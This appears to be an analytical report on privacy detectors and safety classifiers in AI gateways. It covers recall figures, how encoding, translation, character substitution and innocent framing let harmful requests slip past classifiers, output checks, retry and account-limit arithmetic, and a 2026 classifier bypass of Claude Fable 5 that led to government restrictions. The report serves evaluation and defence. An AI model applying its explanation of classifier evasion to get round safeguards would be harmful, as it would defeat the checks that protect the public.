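Presidio mostly searches for identifiers, so it has little chance of finding a person's religion. Privacy Filter's recall was 57% here, but OpenAI reports 98% on a benchmark closer to what the tool was designed for, which shows the risk of relying on a developer's chosen test. The two language models did best, but Vats and colleagues caution that artificial text may state a religion or illness more plainly than real text does. Newer models might do better, but a gateway that has to keep data in-house couldn't use these two or any other model that runs only in the cloud.

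These figures are for individual items, but a router needs to find only one item to keep a whole request local. If a detector finds each item with probability r and its errors are independent, the router misses a request containing n items with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. With a recall of 57%, it misses 43% of requests with one item but about 8% of requests with three. At the same recall, redaction would leave at least one item exposed in 81% of requests with three items.

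The records in *REDACT* contain 24 items on average, so a router would catch many more records than the item-level figures suggest, because it needs to detect only one item in each. A clerk's short question may contain only one item. Errors within a request are also rarely independent. For example, a detector that can't handle Thai names may miss every name in a Thai letter.

Commercial detection services are better at finding some types of data than others. *Can Zero-Shot Commercial APIs Deliver Regulatory-Grade Clinical Text DeIdentification?* (2025) compared several services on about 45,000 items in medical text. Microsoft's Azure service found 93% of identification numbers and 89% of names, while Amazon's found 86% and 76%. Both found fewer than half of the patients' ages. The makers of the top-ranked product wrote the study, so its ranking may be biased, but bias is less likely to explain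 the differences between data types within one service.

Higher figures are common in research on removing names from medical records. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) lists published recalls from 86% to 99.6%, many of them for medical text. It calculates that 88% recall would be enough to protect an anonymised dataset of search queries, under a particular model of risk and assuming one identifier per query. But a gateway with the same recall would let 12% of requests containing one identifier leave the organisation.

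### Why the benchmarks disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as personal data. Hsu and Berlin, who work on AI security at Cisco, relabelled two public test sets using a detailed definition of each type of personal data. In one set, they rejected most of the original labels for five types, including passport and card numbers. Many of the rejected examples were codes with nothing nearby to show what they were. In the other set, they added labels for network addresses inside web links, which the original labels had left out.

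Two language models then reviewed a sample of these changes. They agreed with about 70% of the removals and nearly all the additions, so the new labels are also open to dispute. Even so, the relabeling shows how a detector's recall can change while its output stays the same. For example, a detector that ignores an unexplained code has missed private data under the original labels but not under the new ones.

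Recall also has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, because a detector can get perfect recall by flagging everything. Hsu and Berlin therefore adjusted each detector's threshold to meet the same limit on false alarms across 100,000 real chatbot conversations. This makes the comparison fairer for a gateway, where most traffic is harmless. Their own small model had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons using their labels, and in 9 using the original labels.

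The lowest scores come from *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026), where all eight detectors had an F1 below 14%. This is weak evidence that gateways miss most private data, because about a quarter of the items were labels from company accounts, such as revenue, which are not personal data. A detection also counted only if its type and exact boundaries were correct, but a router could act on one with slightly wrong boundaries. Presidio scored only 13% on email addresses, but *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found that Presidio detected every email address in two other datasets. The low score therefore seems more likely to come from the scoring method than from a failure to recognise email addresses.

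The same study found that Presidio caught every date, but only 13% of the items it flagged as dates were correct. If a router treated every such flag as sensitive, it would send a lot of harmless traffic to the local model. An operator would then have good reason to turn off date detection, and the gateway would miss dates of birth despite the detector's perfect recall in the test.

### When the context makes a request sensitive

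Some private requests contain no identifiers for a detector to find. A manager might ask how to announce the closure of the company's only factory in Leeds before the staff find out. The question contains no name or account number, but it could do serious damage if it leaked.

*LLM-Redactor* tested a related problem, descriptions that identify people through their jobs and relationships, such as a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. The researchers removed the items that the detectors found, then used a small language model to check whether the text still identified the person or organisation. It did in 95% of cases, the same share as before the redaction. Rewriting the text with a local model didn't help either. The percentage is rough because the test used only 20 prompts, but it is clear enough that both methods failed because the identifying details were also the substance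 of the question.

Pattern-based tools can't use context to correct their errors. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) notes that Google's service and Presidio treat any match with a known pattern as sensitive, regardless of the surrounding data. They can therefore flag a harmless public phone number and miss a confidential plan in the same document.

Meta classifies data in its own systems to decide how long to keep it and who may use it. In a June 2026 account of this work, the company says that weak or missing evidence caused most of its classification failures, and that hours spent improving the instructions to the language model brought only marginal gains. For example, a field called "age" looked like a person's age but recorded how long a temporary copy of some data should last. Changing the instructions didn't reliably correct the mistake, but it was corrected reliably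 when Meta gave the model the relevant code and a record of where the data came from.

The "age" example is a false alarm, but missing evidence can also cause misses. For example, a classifier might not recognize a column of plain numbers as salaries. Meta was classifying stored data rather than chat requests, and it published no error rates, so we can't use its experience to estimate how often a gateway fails. But its experience suggests that a gateway could take into account which application sent a request, or whether an attached file came from the personnel department. A router that judges only the user's words doesn't have that evidence.

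### Languages, names and formats

Detectors usually work best in the languages and formats their developers designed them for. Dey trained the ComplianceGate classifier on English text and lists other languages as future work. *LLM-Redactor*'s detectors also target English. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter's performance may vary across languages, scripts and naming conventions. In all 25 languages in *REDACT*, the two general language models performed best and Presidio performed worst, but all five detectors were weak at separating names into their parts.

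An organisation can therefore have good average recall while protecting some customers poorly. Suppose 90% of customers have names that the detector finds 98% of the time, and the other 10% have names that it finds 70% of the time. Overall recall is about 95%, but the smaller group accounts for 62% of the misses. Testers would have to report recall separately for each group to reveal this.

Unusual formats also cause misses. In *REDACT*, Presidio found 23% of items written in full but only 2% of partial ones, such as initials or the last four digits of a number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84% of the partial items. Whether those misses matter depends on the rest of the request. Four digits reveal little by themselves, but they may be enough to identify a customer when the request also includes a surname and a bank.

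Some of these failures are easy to fix. The standard detectors in *LLM-Redactor* let through 80% of employee numbers because no rule described their format. Adding one rule cut that to zero. In an earlier post, Sabnis (2026) traced 10 of Presidio's 13 misses to thresholds, missing rules and unfamiliar formats. Changing the configuration and adding recognisers raised recall from 76% to 98%. This test again used only 60 prompts, and the detector was tuned on the same prompts used to measure it, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Both results still suggest that an organisation should test a detector on its own account and staff numbers before paying for a larger model.

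### Scans, attachments and long inputs

A text detector can't find a number in a photograph unless another program first converts the image to text. If that program reads a 0 as the letter O, the detector can miss a card number because it no longer matches the expected pattern. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, examined 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Nearly 16,000 of the pages contained sensitive personal data, including 2,342 Social Security numbers. The researchers found that changing the conversion program altered the accuracy of models that sort documents by type, such as letters and invoices, by 4 to 8 percentage points. They didn't measure the effect on finding personal data, which could be larger or smaller.

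Some detectors don't accept images. *Ministral 3B PII Preview* supports only text, although the underlying model includes a component for images. If a gateway passes attachments on without converting or checking them, it misses any private data they contain.

Long text can cause a miss in two ways. The classifier may not process text beyond its input limit, which is 128 tokens in Dey's case. Privacy Filter accepts up to 128,000 tokens, which largely removes this problem. But a detector can also miss a secret in text it does process, as Langiu's model did in the server logs, and a larger input limit wouldn't have prevented those leaks.

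These weaknesses matter especially because people often use language models with long documents. A test made up of single sentences can measure recall accurately for short questions, but it gives almost no information about recall on pasted contracts, scanned forms or logs.

### Changes after launch

A detector's recall can fall even if nobody changes the detector, for example when a company introduces a new format for customer numbers, expands into another country or extends the gateway to a department that handles different documents. Meta reports that new product features also change how it interprets its privacy rules, so a fixed set of rules can leave gaps between reviews. The detector studies described here each cover a single point in time, so they don't show how quickly recall declines in a working gateway.

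Attempts to improve a system can lower its recall too. At Meta, fixed rules handle about 85% of classifications, and a language model handles the new or ambiguous cases. Meta once tested a broad rule that let the system classify more data automatically but made it miss more of one sensitive type. Engineers noticed because they were running the rule in the background, where it couldn't affect real decisions, and measuring recall separately for each type. They narrowed the rule before putting it into use.

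## How well do classifiers detect sensitive requests that have been disguised?

Most safety classifiers catch fewer harmful requests once somebody has disguised them. Measured drops in recall range from about 6 percentage points to nearly 80, depending on the disguise and on whether the developers trained the classifier on similar ones. The publicly documented types of disguise are encoding, altered characters, translation, paraphrase and innocent framing. Nearly all of this research concerns requests for dangerous or forbidden help, not private data.

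### Why a model can understand what a classifier misses

A classifier that screens every request has to be fast and cheap to run, so it is usually much smaller than the model behind it. The larger model has been trained on so many languages and formats that it can often work out the meaning of an encoded or translated request. A small classifier trained mostly on plain English may fail to detect the harm in the same request and give it a low score, in which case the router sends it to the more powerful model. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness in Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier from Meta.

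A larger classifier would narrow the gap but would still work only from the text. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that external classifiers have no access to what happens inside the model they protect, which provides a lot of evidence about how the model has interpreted a request.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle and find the harmful instruction inside, but a fast filter doesn't. The filter also can't reject everything that looks like a puzzle, because it can't tell these prompts from innocent ones.

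The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, and it concerns models that the researchers built for the purpose, so it doesn't estimate how often real classifiers fail. Real disguises are often cruder. Encoded text usually looks odd, so a classifier could flag it without decoding it. Yang and colleagues tested a filter of this kind, which measures how improbable a text is as ordinary language. It flagged 29% of disguised harmful requests and 27% of harmless requests in plain English, so it barely distinguished between them.

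### Recall on plain and disguised text

Yang and colleagues took 1,879 harmful prompts from four public collections and disguised each one in ten ways. Llama Guard detected 82% of the original prompts and 57% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's moderation service detected 77% of the originals and 39% of the disguised ones.

These averages depend heavily on which disguises the researchers chose. Llama Guard caught fewer than 5% of requests in each of two encodings, and 33% of requests translated into a less widely supported language. The other seven disguises put the request inside a ready-made template or program code, and Llama Guard's average recall on them works out to about 77%, not far below its recall on plain text. Three of the ten disguises account for about 85% of the drop in average recall.

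*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compared fifteen classifiers on Russian text. The researchers altered 345 harmful requests in eight ways, mostly by changing characters, and did the same to 450 harmless ones. Without the altered harmless requests, a classifier that flags all strange-looking text would appear to be excellent at detecting disguised requests. The table shows six of the fifteen classifiers.

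| Classifier | Recall, plain | Recall, disguised | False-alarm rate, plain | False-alarm rate, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6 billion parameters) | 95% | 87% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 92% | 85% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8 billion) | 90% | 79% | 3% | 3% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (0.6 billion) | 88% | 69% | 3% | 5% |
| PolyGuard (0.5 billion) | 78% | 59% | 4% | 8% |
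| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 62% | 84% | 7% | 24% |

When the text was disguised, twelve of the fifteen classifiers caught fewer sensitive requests, with recall falling by 6 to 19 percentage points. The three Llama Guard models caught more, but their false-alarm rates also rose, which suggests that they were partly reacting to the strange appearance of the text. The smaller YuFeng model lost 19 points of recall and the larger one lost 11, which fits the idea that smaller classifiers are easier to fool. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's results probably overstate its performance, because its developers wrote this test and used it while building the model.

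### Innocent framing and unfamiliar prompts

A harmful request can be much harder for classifiers to detect when it is given a respectable purpose. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten classifiers on 1,445 prompts, including 145 new ones, many of which presented harmful requests as research or business tasks. The best classifier overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Because 135 of the new prompts were harmful, 33.8% is close to the share of harmful new prompts it detected.

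Young suspects that the classifiers had seen some of the public prompts in training. They may well have, but the new prompts were also subtler, so the comparison can't separate the effect of memorisation from that of difficulty. The 91.0% also counts harmless prompts that were correctly let through. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, but it was one of two classifiers that sometimes wrote harmful content instead of giving a verdict. A router would need a rule for handling those cases.

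Oblakov and colleagues provide clearer evidence that familiar test prompts inflate recall. Their model caught 99.9% of 4,417 Russian attacks, but at least 27% of that set overlapped with its training data. It caught 88% of the same attacks in English, and 91% of 156 Russian attacks that the developers had set aside until the model was finished.

Results for the same classifier can also differ greatly between studies. Young found that the Llama Guard models caught between 4.5% and 21.8% of harmful prompts, far below the 57% that Yang and colleagues measured for one of those models on disguised text. The studies used different prompts, gave the classifier different instructions, and interpreted its output differently. A recall figure from either study may therefore be a poor guide to how well a classifier will perform in an operator's own gateway.

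### Converting the text first

One defence converts a request to a standard form before it reaches the classifier. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a paper on a fast prompt classifier, reports that decoding 100 encoded prompts raised recall from 7% to 100%. Yang and colleagues put a similar step in front of Llama Guard, and average recall across their ten disguises rose from 58% to 76%.

Decoding only helps with transformations that the developers expected. It doesn't help with paraphrase or innocent framing, because the text is already in plain language. Translation is harder to undo than an encoding. Yang and colleagues' system still missed about 24% of translated requests after further training.

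DecipherGuard's conversion step can create the same privacy problem as a cloud detector, because the prototype used an outside translation service. Yang and colleagues say a production system should run a translation model locally instead. They tested for false alarms only on plain English, so it is unclear how the system would treat a programmer who pastes in encoded data for an ordinary reason.

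### Training on disguised examples

Developers can also train the classifier on disguised requests, which helped DecipherGuard more than decoding did. Training alone raised Llama Guard's recall on disguised requests from 58% to 92%, and adding the decoding step raised it to 94%. But the training and test prompts used the same ten disguises, and the same underlying requests could appear in both sets. The result is therefore good evidence about known disguises but almost none about new ones.

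Even a small change to a known disguise can help harmful requests evade a classifier. An early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro was trained on a form of character substitution that differed from the test's form in only a handful of letters, and it missed 67.5% of the harmful requests disguised with the test's form. After the developers made the two forms match and rebalanced the training data, the model missed 12.5%. They changed several things at once, so fixing the mismatch may not explain the whole improvement, but the early version had clearly not learned to recognize harmful requests under character substitution in general.

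Better recall on disguised text often brings more false alarms. Oblakov and colleagues tried six rounds of additional data and one change of training objective. These changes repeatedly raised both the share of disguised harmful requests caught and the share of disguised harmless ones flagged, or lowered both. All their versions were the same small size, so a larger classifier might avoid this trade-off.

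In DecipherGuard, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.13% to 1.12%, or from about 3 in 2,000 harmless requests to about 22. Yang and colleagues call this increase modest, which it is on their test set, but it could matter more than the gain in recall on live traffic. If one request in 2,000 were harmful and all harmful requests were disguised, the share of flagged requests that were harmful would fall from about 18% to 4%.

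The threshold matters here too, because a disguise can lower a request's score but still leave it above the scores of other requests. *Reflex-Guard* missed all 60 prompts with one structured disguise at its standard threshold but caught all of them at a much lower one, with no false alarms on 2,000 harmless samples. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports a similar pattern. In one version of the classifier, the average score for self-harm content fell from 0.81 on ordinary test texts to 0.27 on attack prompts, but most of the self-harm prompts still ranked above the others.

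Lowering the threshold is much riskier when nobody knows which disguise to expect. The developers tuned the settings of *Baszta*'s final model on 172 of 520 attack prompts. The model had an F1 score of 93% on the full 520 but flagged every harmless text in a separate test. The attack set contained no harmless examples, so tuning did not penalize false alarms. After the developers retuned the model on a balanced set, it flagged 5.5% of harmless texts, and its F1 score on the attack prompts fell to 78%.

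### Constitutional Classifiers and checks on the answer

In January 2025, Anthropic published a defence that combined training on disguised examples with a check on the model's answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", written rules on which kinds of content to allow or restrict. A language model without safety training used the rules to write harmful and harmless requests and answers. The researchers translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples, had a model generate further attacks, and added ordinary harmless requests.

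They trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier estimates, after each token the model writes, whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop the answer partway through. Developers can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

The study tested two versions. To test the first, a prototype, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours on it (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

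The second version was far more usable than the prototype. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and required 23.7% more compute to run the model. It also cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks about chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%. The study's outside participants attacked only the prototype, so their thousands of hours of failed attempts are not evidence about the second version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design.

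Checking answers as well as requests made attacks less likely to succeed. On a sample of prompts from the outside participants, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only its own safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. An output classifier can catch a dangerous answer to a request that looked innocent. Larger classifiers were also more robust, as expected if disguises work because small classifiers miss meanings that larger models understand.

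Output checks have several limits as a complement to routing:

- They come too late for private data, which has already reached the outside model by the time it answers.
- The answer can be in code too. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication.
- The software around the classifier can fail. A flaw in the prototype let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.
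- They produce false alarms of their own. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 4% of safe answers in one test but 40 out of 71 in another, where the answers continued role-play from attempted jailbreaks.

Ball and colleagues identify a theoretical limit on filters in cases where it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful. They construct harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

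### What repeated attempts do

A low miss rate offers less protection against someone who can keep trying. Suppose the classifier misses each disguised request with probability m, and the attempts are independent. It catches all n attempts with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one miss is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

| Miss probability per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
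|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a classifier catches 99% of disguised requests, a person who makes a hundred attempts will probably get at least one through. If it catches 99.9%, the person needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance.

Independence is a poor assumption, though, and the error can go in either direction. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score will flag an identical request the hundredth time if it flagged it the first time. Some requests are also much harder to get through than others. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, over 30 reports contained a reasonably detailed answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. Suppose half of all requests never get past the classifier and the other half do so 2% of the time. The average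 miss rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one miss in a hundred attempts at a randomly chosen request is 43%, instead of the 63% that independence would give.

The miss rate rises as a person learns what works. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's own summary, describes a public test in February 2025 that fits this pattern. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

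The test made it easier than usual to learn how to get past the classifiers. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers or investigate people who repeatedly triggered them. A safety router may provide some of the same feedback. If an app shows that it has switched to the fallback model, the user learns at once that the classifier flagged the request. The user would not learn whether an answer that got through is correct.

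A single missed request doesn't always cause serious harm. One leaked customer file is already a breach, but a complicated scientific project may need many correct answers. In a model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten independent steps is only 0.6%. This calculation allows only one attempt per step, and an attacker who can retry each step will do much better.

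### How account limits change the sum

Account limits reduce the number of attempts a user can make. If a provider closes an account after k flags, the chance that at least one request gets past the classifier before then is 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ, where m is the chance that the classifier misses any one attempt. With m at 1% and a limit of five flags, that is about 5%. A person with 20 accounts would get 100 attempts, which raises the chance to about 63%. The protection depends on how hard it is to open another account and whether the provider can tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

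A strict limit will also catch innocent people. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.38% of harmless conversations and these errors are independent, a person has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least five flags over 1,000 harmless conversations. Counting only recent flags would help, but it would also let an attacker stay under the limit by spreading out their attempts.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest measuring how much time the safeguards add to an attacker's work. Their hypothetical provider uses suspensions, bans and identity checks, and updates its classifiers every day so that a successful disguise soon stops working. Suppose a project requires r harmful requests. An attacker making Q requests an hour would need r/Q hours on an unguarded model. If evading the safeguards takes another E(r) hours, the attacker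 needs r/Q + E(r) hours to reach the same chance of success. The safeguards work if the extra time makes enough attackers give up.

To estimate E(r), the provider pays skilled testers to attack the system. It doesn't ban them, because repeated bans would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. Instead, it tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and that time determines the penalty.

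This approach suits projects that take weeks and many requests, because the provider has time to notice an attacker and fix the weakness. Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats as an open problem. If a few answers can cause serious harm, a ban after the fifth flag may come too late.

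## What happened when Claude Fable 5 relied on routing?

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, after learning that researchers had bypassed its classifiers. Anthropic took the model offline for nearly three weeks. The company then found that weaker models, including the fallback model, could do what Fable 5 had done when its classifiers were bypassed. Much of the debate since has been about how serious such a bypass is.

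### One model in two forms

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations responsible for critical software use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix vulnerabilities. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model. Distillation means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

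Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for both models, indicates how much ability the router had to withhold. In a test of writing working attacks on an outdated version of Firefox, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Their scores were much closer in a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities from a description, at 83.8% and 78.1%. Sending a request to Opus 4.8 therefore removed most of the ability to write attacks but little of the ability to reproduce known vulnerabilities.

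When a request was flagged in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered it automatically and the user saw a notice. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal instead, unless they had set up a fallback.

Anthropic also restricted help with building frontier AI systems. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 gave degraded answers to prompts asking for this help. By 11 June, Anthropic had changed this safeguard so that an Opus model answered instead.

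### What the launch tests measured

At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. That figure measures how rarely the classifiers interrupted people, but not how often they were right. Suppose that 5% of sessions triggered a fallback and that one session in 1,000 came from someone with bad intentions. Even with perfect recall, 98% of the flagged sessions would have been harmless. Many of these would have been flagged by design, since Anthropic had decided to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 until it could narrow the range of requests it rerouted.

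The system card gives a figure closer to recall for undisguised requests. On ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve attacking part of the Chrome browser, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%. They took an average of 27 turns to do so, and an attacker could still benefit if the earlier turns contained useful work.

Several groups also tried to get past the classifiers. Many attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards instead of Fable 5.

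| Tester | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two jailbreaks, each limited to one of the simpler tasks, in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | No jailbreak in 2,000 submissions |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Completed a Firefox attack and several simpler tasks, but found no universal jailbreak |
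| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No success in about 20 hours on a ransomware task |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | No harmful answers to single requests, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fable 5's launch safeguards | Harmful answers to single requests within hours, and some steps of longer attacks about two days later |

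Anthropic's headline claim was that the bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The hours are an estimate based on the 100,000 public attempts, or about 36 seconds per attempt, so many were probably quick tries. The private bounty did target Fable 5. If its 2,000 submissions were independent, zero successes would suggest a success rate below about 0.15% per submission, at 95% confidence. But participants in these competitions couldn't automate their attacks through the developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a determined attacker might be able to do. Anthropic says these restrictions limit its confidence in the results.

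The unnamed partner and AISI both tested single requests against the launch safeguards, but their results seem to conflict. The most likely explanation is that the partner used public techniques, while AISI's testers developed their own. Developers can train a classifier on public techniques, so a perfect score against them is weak evidence about new ones. AISI's testers had not reliably completed long attacks when Fable 5 launched, but they were still trying. AISI also cautioned that its time to success did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models.

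Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it did not promise that they would stop every attack. It planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Trajectory Labs needed five days just to adapt its Firefox approach from an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version, which is roughly the difficulty Anthropic was aiming for.

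The automated attacker completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5 but 57% on the fallback model, Opus 4.8, with that model's normal safeguards. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its older models could usually do, some of them as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. Someone who wanted help with one of these would therefore have done better to choose Opus 4.8 from the start. The router could only keep attackers from using abilities that the weaker model didn't already offer.

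### The safety margin and the four categories

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the model's return, gives the company's fullest explanation of the classifiers' settings. Anthropic made the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company accepted more false alarms so that it could release the model's other abilities widely.

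In a later post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders can benefit.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
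| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, and treat any block as a probable false alarm |

Some of these distinctions are very hard to draw from the text of a request. A security consultant and a criminal may ask for the same penetration test, and the difference is whether the system's owner has agreed to it. Searches for vulnerabilities are even harder to classify as high-risk or low-risk, because the answer depends on whether other models could find the same flaw, which nobody knows until the search is over. The line between the two also moves whenever another company releases a better model. A wide margin reduces the need for such judgements, because the router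 can send nearly all of these requests to the fallback model, but it also denies many defenders the stronger model.

The margin also affects how serious a bypass is. Anthropic distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which unlock only behaviour inside the margin, narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. In each case the classifier has missed something it should have flagged, but a minor jailbreak only gives the user help that Anthropic would have been fairly comfortable giving anyway. An outsider who sees Fable 5 do something that Anthropic normally blocks can't easily tell which kind of jailbreak it is. Anthropic published its detailed list of categories only after Fable 5 had returned.

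### The bypass and the shutdown

Amazon researchers found that requests resembling routine defensive work could lead Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic about the bypass, and that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that the cyber abilities of other companies' models worried him as well. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

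On Friday 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. Herrera and Nolan say it told the company to either fix the bypass or withdraw the models, while Axios' source at Anthropic said it ordered the company to take them down. Shortly after 5 p.m. in Washington, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls by letter. Anthropic now needed government approval before any foreign national could use them, in the United States or abroad.

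The letter didn't bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the rule also covered its own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had withdrawn both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Because of a concern about one kind of cybersecurity request, customers lost the stronger model for all their work, even though the classifiers had never intervened in the great majority of sessions.

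On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What weaker models could do

While the model was offline, Anthropic tested whether the bypass had given users anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Amazon's report described vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them too. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the single demonstration of an exploit could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

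The result for Opus 4.8 matters most for judging the router. If the classifier had flagged the researchers' requests, the router would have sent them to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. Anthropic's first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), had already said that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass. By this account, the classifier missed requests it should have flagged, but the researchers gained little or nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 would have given them.

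However, this comparison shows only that the vulnerabilities in the report were easy to find, not how the same technique would have performed on more difficult code. Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 is greatest on hard tasks, so if the technique had also worked on those, it might have exposed flaws that no weaker model could find. Anthropic says that the technique gave access to only one borderline behaviour and exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos-class models. Its post gives no results for the technique on harder targets, so readers have to rely on the company's claim.

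### Why officials and experts disagreed

Government officials worried as much about the model behind the classifiers as about the vulnerabilities in the report. Sources told Axios that the researchers had reached parts of Mythos that posed a threat to national security. An official said that other companies' models didn't raise the same concern because they weren't at Mythos's level. If a model is dangerous enough, any gap in its classifiers looks alarming because nobody can be sure how far someone could exploit it.

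Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. Axios quotes a source familiar with the government's thinking who said that the company could have avoided the controls by fixing the bypass or pausing access instead of dismissing the problem. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had played down the risk and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had set its deadline without giving details of the threat.

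Other concerns had been building before the launch. Semafor linked the controls to fears that China would gain access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also learned that one partner with access to Mythos was a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of having ties to China. These pressures make the shutdown a poor measure of how serious the bypass was. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that there had been no review by other government agencies and that the law did not require one.

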